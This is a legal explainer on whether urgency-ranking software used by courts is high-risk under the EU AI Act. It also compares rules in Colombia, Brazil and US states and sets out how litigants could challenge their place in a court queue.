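The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. One category covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. A case-ranking tool could plausibly be inside or outside this category.

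No court has to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because the July amendments postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies the amendments as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The rules will apply to the category that includes courts from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

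The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), which covers several tools similar to case-ranking software.

| What the tool does | How the draft classifies it |
|---|---|
| Assigns cases to judges by specialty, workload and holidays | Outside the category, as ancillary administration |
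| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Arguably inside, but exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Sorts new claims and recommends whether they are admissible | Inside, with no exemption |
| Finds relevant precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts | Inside, with no exemption |

None of the draft's practical examples for courts is a tool that ranks cases by urgency. The argument for not treating such tools as high-risk is that the order of hearings doesn't determine who wins. The list of high-risk uses is also exhaustive, and it includes setting priorities for emergency first responders but has no equivalent entry for courts.

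However, a tool that estimates how much harm delay would do has to interpret the facts of a case. If the law sets a test for priority, the tool also helps apply that test, and the European Commission reads "applying the law" broadly enough to include assessing a single element of a case. Delay can also affect the outcome of a case, for example when a witness forgets what happened.

The answer probably depends on the program's design. Sorting cases by filing date and legal deadline looks like administration, while reading a tenant's file and estimating how another month would affect her looks more like what the admissibility tool does.

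Even if a ranking tool counts as preparatory, it loses the exemption if it profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, economic situation or behavior. Measuring urgency well often requires this kind of evaluation. A vendor who wants to avoid the high-risk rules therefore has a reason to leave the tenant's health out of the score, which would make the tool worse at finding urgent cases.

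Adding a human reviewer would not be enough for an exemption, because under the draft human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory. Who sets the dates may matter more, since under the draft a body acting purely as an administrator is not a judicial authority. The same software might therefore be high-risk in a country where judges decide the order of cases but not where a separate office does.

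The guidelines are provisional and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

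### Rules in Colombia, Brazil and US states

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case about health care for a child with autism. An appeal judge had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before consulting the chatbot. It also set out principles for judges, including that they should be open about using AI, check its output and not let it replace human reasoning. The court ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, and the council did so in December 2024.

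The ruling concerns generative AI, and treating it as a rule about ranking would be a stretch. But the judge was protected because he had reasoned through the case before using the chatbot, and that reason would not protect a court that follows a ranked list. Ranking software orders the cases before anyone has read the files.

**Brazil.** Resolution 615 of 2025, from the National Council of Justice, deals more directly with software that sorts cases. It bars systems that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behavior as a basis for judicial decisions, so a Brazilian judge could not use COMPAS as the judge in *Loomis* did. It treats software that extracts information to classify and group cases as low risk if a person supervises it, but generally treats identifying people's behavioral patterns as high risk. A simple sorting tool would probably be low risk, but one that estimated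 how vulnerable each party was might not be, for much the same reason as in the EU.

**US states.** No single national rule governs AI in state courts, and the strictest state laws concern bail. Idaho requires the data and records used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection. It also lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores and bars developers from invoking trade secrecy to block a request for evidence in a criminal case. Loomis sought much the same access but did not get it. California requires agencies that use pretrial risk tools to validate them at least every three years and publish the studies. Neither law covers software that ranks a court's cases.

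Newer court policies mostly address chatbots. A California court rule adopted in 2025 requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy on confidentiality, accuracy, bias and disclosure. The rule defines generative AI as systems that produce content such as text or images. It would not cover a program that only multiplies five facts by five weights, even if that program affected far more people than a chatbot that drafts memos.

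### Challenging a place in the queue

A party who thinks a case is ranked too low can argue that the tool used a wrong fact or lacked an important one, that the court misapplied its own priority rules, or that the tool treats a group of people worse than others.

Wrong and missing facts are the easiest problems to correct, if people know about them. The court would have to tell the parties that software helped set the order of cases, which facts it used, which priority tier the case is in and whom to contact. A tenant who learns that the form had no entry for housing can then report that she is sleeping in a car. Whoever reviews her report needs the authority to move the case and has to act quickly. In the earlier queueing example, unflagged cases waited 11 days on average, so a review that took two weeks would usually come too late.

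The order itself is harder to challenge. To prove that her case should be ahead of the one in 12th place, the tenant would need to see a stranger's file, which may be confidential. The people in that case would also want a say before they lost their date. It is therefore more practical to let parties argue that their case meets the criteria for a higher tier, because that doesn't require comparing it with anyone else's.

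Some legal rights to an early hearing don't depend on the tool. In California civil cases, a party over 70 whose health requires it can obtain a trial date within 120 days. Defendants in US criminal cases have a constitutional right to a speedy trial. To decide whether it was violated, courts weigh the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the defendant asked for a faster trial and the harm done. The European Court of Human Rights considers what was at stake for the person when it decides whether a case took longer than a "reasonable time". These rights help mainly against long delays. A low score would not defeat such a claim, and the court would still be responsible for a delay it blamed on its software.

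Trade secrecy may be a weaker obstacle in the EU than it was in Wisconsin. In Austria, a customer was refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions with serious effects, but it is unsettled whether that includes a hearing list that staff can change. If case ranking counts as high-risk under the AI Act, people seriously affected by a ranking could also ask the court that used the tool to explain the tool's role in the decision.

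Showing that the tool disadvantages a group requires the records and sample sizes described above, which no single party is likely to have. In the United States, a constitutional claim of racial discrimination also generally requires proof of intent, so unequal error rates alone would rarely be enough. EU discrimination law can prohibit unjustified disparities without proof of intent, but someone still has to measure them. A public defender's office or a tenants' organization is better placed to bring such a challenge than someone waiting for a hearing, but the court must have kept the old lists.
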